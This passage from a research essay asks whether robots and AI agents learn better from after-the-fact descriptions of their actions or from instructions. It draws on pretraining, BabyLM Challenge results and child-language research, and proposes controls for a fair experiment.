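A rough calculation shows how much less information an agent gets from a description it can already predict. Information theory measures the information in a message in bits, and a message that is harder to predict carries more of them. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. In the earlier example with 100 possible outcomes, an untrained agent finds all 100 descriptions equally likely after it acts, so hearing the right one gives it log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If a pretrained agent can already predict the right description 99% of the time, hearing it gives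 the agent about 0.15 bits on average.

Pretraining removes most of the need to teach an agent what words mean. It also makes the research on children less relevant, because nearly all of that research measures vocabulary. An agent still has to learn what a few phrases refer to in each household, such as which knife is "the good knife".

Descriptions can still provide data for new skills. A robot may understand "fold the towel" but be unable to select the arm movements that will do it. A description that pairs the sentence with movements that worked gives it an example. But a vision-language model can often write that description cheaply, so a person's time is better spent describing things the model can't observe. A cook can report that the robot burned the sauce, and an office worker can report that the agent emailed the wrong Mr Patel. Both descriptions tell the agent what its action did,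 which is useful even if it already understands the words.

Knowing what actions achieve also helps agents learn words. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) trained neural networks to predict how an action would change what they saw. This sped up the learning of verbs more than nouns, and of result verbs, such as "open", more than manner verbs. The meaning of "open" is largely a change, so a learner that can already predict the change mostly needs a name for it. This fits the uncertain finding that children learn such verbs best when they hear them after the action.

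Some researchers doubt that a machine can learn language from text and get a body later. Röder (2026), in *Language Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Goal-Oriented Robotics*, points out that toddlers solve problems before they can talk, and asks whether connecting words to the world can be an afterthought. He trains simulated robots on language and experience together, using hindsight relabelling. In one version, a synthetic caretaker supplies the new sentences. In another, the robot learns to produce them itself, which Röder compares to children talking to themselves. He reports that both methods greatly reduced the amount of experience the robots needed.

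His question is still partly open, since robots might be better if they learned in a child's order. But the leading robot models add the body later, which shows that this order works well enough to be useful.

### Learning from as few words as a child

Researchers can make the comparison closer by training models on much less text. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, which is closer to the amount a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) quotes the organisers' reasoning that reducing the differences between models and humans makes results from models more likely to apply to humans. By the same reasoning, findings about children are more likely to apply to these models than to one trained on much of the internet.

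Speech that is enough for a child seems to be poor training material for a model that learns only from text. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children aged 6 to 36 months heard. With more text, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. A child who hears "Put it there" can see what "it" is and where "there" is, but the transcript omits both.

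In 2025 the competition let small models learn from a larger one. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model rate a student model's stories for readability, coherence and creativity. A million words of this interactive learning improved the student's storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary training.

The benefit didn't extend to language in general. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a baseline in which a teacher model corrected the student's text. The student averaged 37.3 across the competition's tests, compared with 36.2 for the same kind of network trained on text alone. A better network with no teacher reached 43.5. The organisers conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as plain training on text.

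Neither teacher described what the student had done. One gave it scores and the other supplied better versions. These results therefore show that interaction can be an efficient way to learn a particular skill, but they don't test the case for descriptions.

### What a fair experiment would hold equal

A defender of the analogy can reply that it was only meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers would then test in experiments on agents. Kovač and colleagues call concepts from developmental psychology "signposts for AI", which give researchers directions and short-term goals. This position is sensible and doesn't depend on the fourth premise. But taking it means giving up the original argument, because parents' use of descriptions would then be a reason to test descriptions, not to prefer them.

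The test would have to compare descriptions with instructions directly, and existing studies show how easily such a comparison can be unfair. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people used three methods to teach a robot to carry a mug of coffee, but the methods differed in how much language they involved and how specific it was. In the study of comparative feedback, people who used words watched one attempt per response, while those who chose between attempts watched two, so they did more work for the same number of responses. *CIVIL* (2025) avoided this problem by giving people the same total time to train a robot, whether they only demonstrated a task or also talked and placed markers on objects.

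If the question is what a robot's owner should do, the comparison should hold the teacher's effort equal. Suppose each attempt takes the robot 30 seconds and each sentence takes the teacher 5. Someone giving descriptions has to watch each attempt, so they can give about 100 in an hour. Someone giving instructions can leave after each sentence if a program checks the results, so they can give 720 in an hour of their time.

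Whether descriptions or instructions work better then depends on the agent's existing skills. An untrained agent that produces one of 100 outcomes at random would succeed at about 7 of the 720 instructions, whereas the describer would give it about 100 correct examples. A pretrained agent that already succeeds half the time would get 360 successes from the instructions. If no program can check the results, the person giving instructions has to watch the agent too, and can no longer give more instructions than the describer gives descriptions. The experiment should therefore include agents at several levels of skill, both with and without automatic checks.

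Researchers could test whether describing is better in itself by holding the number of words and the information per utterance equal. They could use the same content in both conditions, so that one agent hears "Put the red cup on the shelf" before acting and another hears "You put the red cup on the shelf" after doing so. If the teacher also told the first agent whether it had succeeded, that feedback would count towards the teacher's words. But if descriptions are better because each one tells an untrained agent more, matching the information would remove the advantage that an owner would want to use. The researchers would therefore have to report results both with and without matching.

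All groups of teachers would need the same amount of practice, because training made a big difference to the teachers in Sun and colleagues' study. The agents should start from the same model, get the same help with exploration and be tested on new requests from people who didn't teach them.

Two more conditions would be worth adding. In one, teachers could both describe and instruct as they liked, since people seem to do this when they are free to choose. In the other, a vision-language model would write all the descriptions. If agents learned as much from the model's descriptions as from people's, a robot's owner would have little reason to narrate what it is doing, even if narrating feels natural with a child.
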